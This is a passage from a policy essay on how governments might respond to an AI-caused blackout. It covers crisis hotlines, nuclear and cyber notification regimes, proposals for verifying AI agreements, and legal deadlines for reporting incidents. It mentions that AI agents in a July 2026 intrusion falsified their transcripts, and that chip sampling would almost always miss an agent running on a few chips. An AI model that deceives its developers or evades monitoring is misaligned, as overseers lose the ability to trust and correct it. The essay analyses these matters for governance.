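|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2001 | An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | American officials could not reach senior Chinese counterparts for about 12 hours |
| 4 February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary |

Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, complained in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its crisis line to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. One common explanation is that Chinese officials will not speak in a crisis until their leaders have agreed on a position. Another is that the Chinese government worries that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Both explanations would also apply to a crisis involving AI.

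An unanswered call is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that a particular state launched the agent behind the blackout. If that state would fail to answer 90% of the time when guilty and 70% of the time when innocent, an unanswered call raises the probability of its guilt only to about 36%. Officials in a crisis might easily treat it as much stronger evidence.

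The American and Chinese armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the ministry's text. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes this as part of an effort to speed up work on military communications. TechSpot reports that security experts from both countries have asked for a separate military hotline so that an accidental or unauthorised act by an AI is not mistaken for an attack, but that neither government had publicly endorsed the idea. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina proposed that the two countries also rehearse such scenarios, jointly or in parallel. Rehearsals might reduce unanswered calls by showing each side who is supposed to answer.

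### Nuclear accidents and cyber contact lists

Governments wrote the rules on reporting nuclear accidents after the Soviet Union failed to report the Chernobyl accident promptly. The reactor exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced an accident on the evening of 28 April, almost three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout that morning.

Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident might send dangerous radiation across a border, the government must tell the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply information about the release, the weather, measurements and protective measures. It must also report the "assumed or established" cause, which is sensible in an emergency because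 the government can send its best guess before finishing an investigation.

But this duty has no enforcement mechanism. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. Scientists traced the air back to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia's state nuclear company denied that the ruthenium came from any of its sites. Other countries still knew that something had happened because they could measure the air themselves, but they would not have the same independent access to an AI agent's transcripts.

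Governments have mostly agreed on whom to call about cyberattacks. In 2013 the OSCE, a security organisation whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, asked its members to name contacts for cyber incidents. The UN opened a worldwide directory in May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. Each country can list a diplomat and a technical expert, and UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts respond.

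These lists could save the blackout's victims some time, especially if the four countries rarely dealt with one another. But member states take part voluntarily and decide what to answer, and the lists do not oblige anyone to hand over evidence. Little public evidence shows how either list performs in a serious crisis.

### Checking a government's account

New START shows how notification and verification can work together, and what happens when notifications continue without inspections. The United States and Russia notified each other when they moved or changed their missiles and bombers, monitored each other by satellite, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, but notifications continued until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Before the suspension, while notifications were still arriving,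 the United States said that it could not certify Russian compliance.

No treaty provides for anything similar with AI, but researchers have published several proposals. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, assesses ten methods, most of them borrowed from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They differ greatly in how much a state would have to give away:

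| Method | What it could show | What the state would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and energy data | That a large data centre exists and is running | Nothing willingly, since others can collect much of this without permission |
| Tracking the location of chips | Where AI chips are | The sites of its computing, possibly including military ones |
| Inspections of data centres | What equipment is there, and perhaps how the operator uses it | Layout, security arrangements and some information about customers |
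| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the chips run only declared kinds of work | Records of activity, ideally in a form that hides the content |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about undeclared projects | Access to people who also know legitimate secrets |

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one approach in technical detail. While a developer trains a model, each chip occasionally stores a short code computed from the model's current weights, and the developer keeps a full record of the training. Inspectors later collect a random sample of chips and check whether the codes match the record, repeating parts of the training if necessary. They could do this at a site that both they and the developer trust, so that the weights never leave it.

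Random sampling of chips works well for detecting large projects. If an undeclared project used 1% of a country's chips, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the project's chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But running an agent takes far less computing than training a large model. If the agent ran on eight chips out of a million, the same inspection would miss it more than 99% of the time.

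The proposals are mainly for checking whether a state is following agreed rules on building and deploying AI, so they are poorly suited to an emergency. After the blackout, other governments would want to know what one agent did on one morning. Records from monitoring devices might help, but only if the devices were already in place and covered the right machines. Baker and colleagues say that most of the technology does not yet exist or lacks serious testing. Inspectors would also need time to travel, and a government would need time to decide whether to let them in.

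Verification is also politically difficult. Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. China might therefore suspect that a chip-tracking device was really meant to enforce American export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These would be easier to agree on, but they would not allow either side to check an account of a disaster.

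### When should an incident trigger an alert?

An alert system needs a threshold, and the choice affects its speed. Gomez and colleagues tested a system that accepts an event only if AI was a cause, which keeps out unrelated disasters. This condition would also delay the response to the blackout, because nobody could establish the cause on the first morning. Requiring only low confidence that AI was a cause might avoid the delay, but officials would then have to accept many false alarms.

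The International Health Regulations avoid the problem by basing reports on an outbreak's effects rather than its cause. Under a similar rule for AI, governments would report a serious event first and find out afterwards whether AI was involved. But an AI channel would then fill up with reports of ordinary power cuts and software faults, like those of November 2026. The test-ban network has the same difficulty with earthquakes, and it has computers and analysts to separate them from possible nuclear tests.

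China is adding AI to its existing system for handling emergencies. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, covers AI security incidents, and the wider framework has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the safety policies of leading AI developers could fill many of the gaps in the prevention and warning phases. Under such policies, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides in advance what protective measures each result would require.

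This could make it easier for China and the United States to agree on thresholds, since companies in both countries might then be measuring similar things. A dangerous ability is a reason for precautions, but it doesn't show that an incident has begun. Dozens of models might cross the same threshold, so on the day of the blackout investigators would have, at best, a list of models that could have caused it.

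### Reporting deadlines in law

Developers and operators are likely to know before governments do, so laws that require them to report incidents could matter more than a hotline. The main deadlines are these:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider becomes aware |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
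| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened |

These are outer limits, and the EU's law requires companies to report immediately once they establish a likely link between the AI system and the harm. They may send an incomplete report first. For the most capable general-purpose models, the law requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

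None of these deadlines guarantees information within hours. If deaths doubled every six hours, as in the earlier example, they would multiply by 16 before California's shortest deadline, by 256 before the EU's and by 4,096 before New York's. Growth would probably slow long before then, but the report would probably also have become less useful.

The reporting deadlines also don't start to run until the company knows about the incident, which is what took so long in July 2026. Under a 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have had until 21 July to report the Hugging Face intrusion, the day after it made the connection. It told the public that day anyway. A legal deadline is more useful when a company knows about an incident and would prefer to wait.

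The definitions leave further gaps. California's law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, so the July intrusion probably would not have qualified on that ground. The law also covers deception that undermines a developer's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents' falsified transcripts met that definition. In Europe, a company might claim that a blackout was not "irreversible" because the power came back, and that it therefore had ten days to report the deaths instead of two days to report the disruption.

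Even a prompt report might not reach the countries that need it. A developer in San Francisco reports to California's Office of Emergency Services or, if lives are at immediate risk, to the police or another suitable authority. California may pass the information to the federal government, which may then tell the Chinese government. Each step depends on someone choosing to take it, and the US-China channel has no published trigger that would make that last step automatic.

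The victims may have to report sooner. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, electricity and water companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and say whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. This would probably be the first formal report of a European blackout. It would contain no transcripts, but national authorities could use it to work out where to look for server records while those still existed. Companies would have to send it even if nobody knew that AI was involved.

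### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents with each other, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that they set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

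The Call could still speed up the response in some cases, because it includes both developers and governments, so an alert from OpenAI would not have to pass through Washington first. The companies could act on the alert within hours if they wanted to. In July, though, the Call would have made no difference until OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, and by then the two companies were already sharing evidence.
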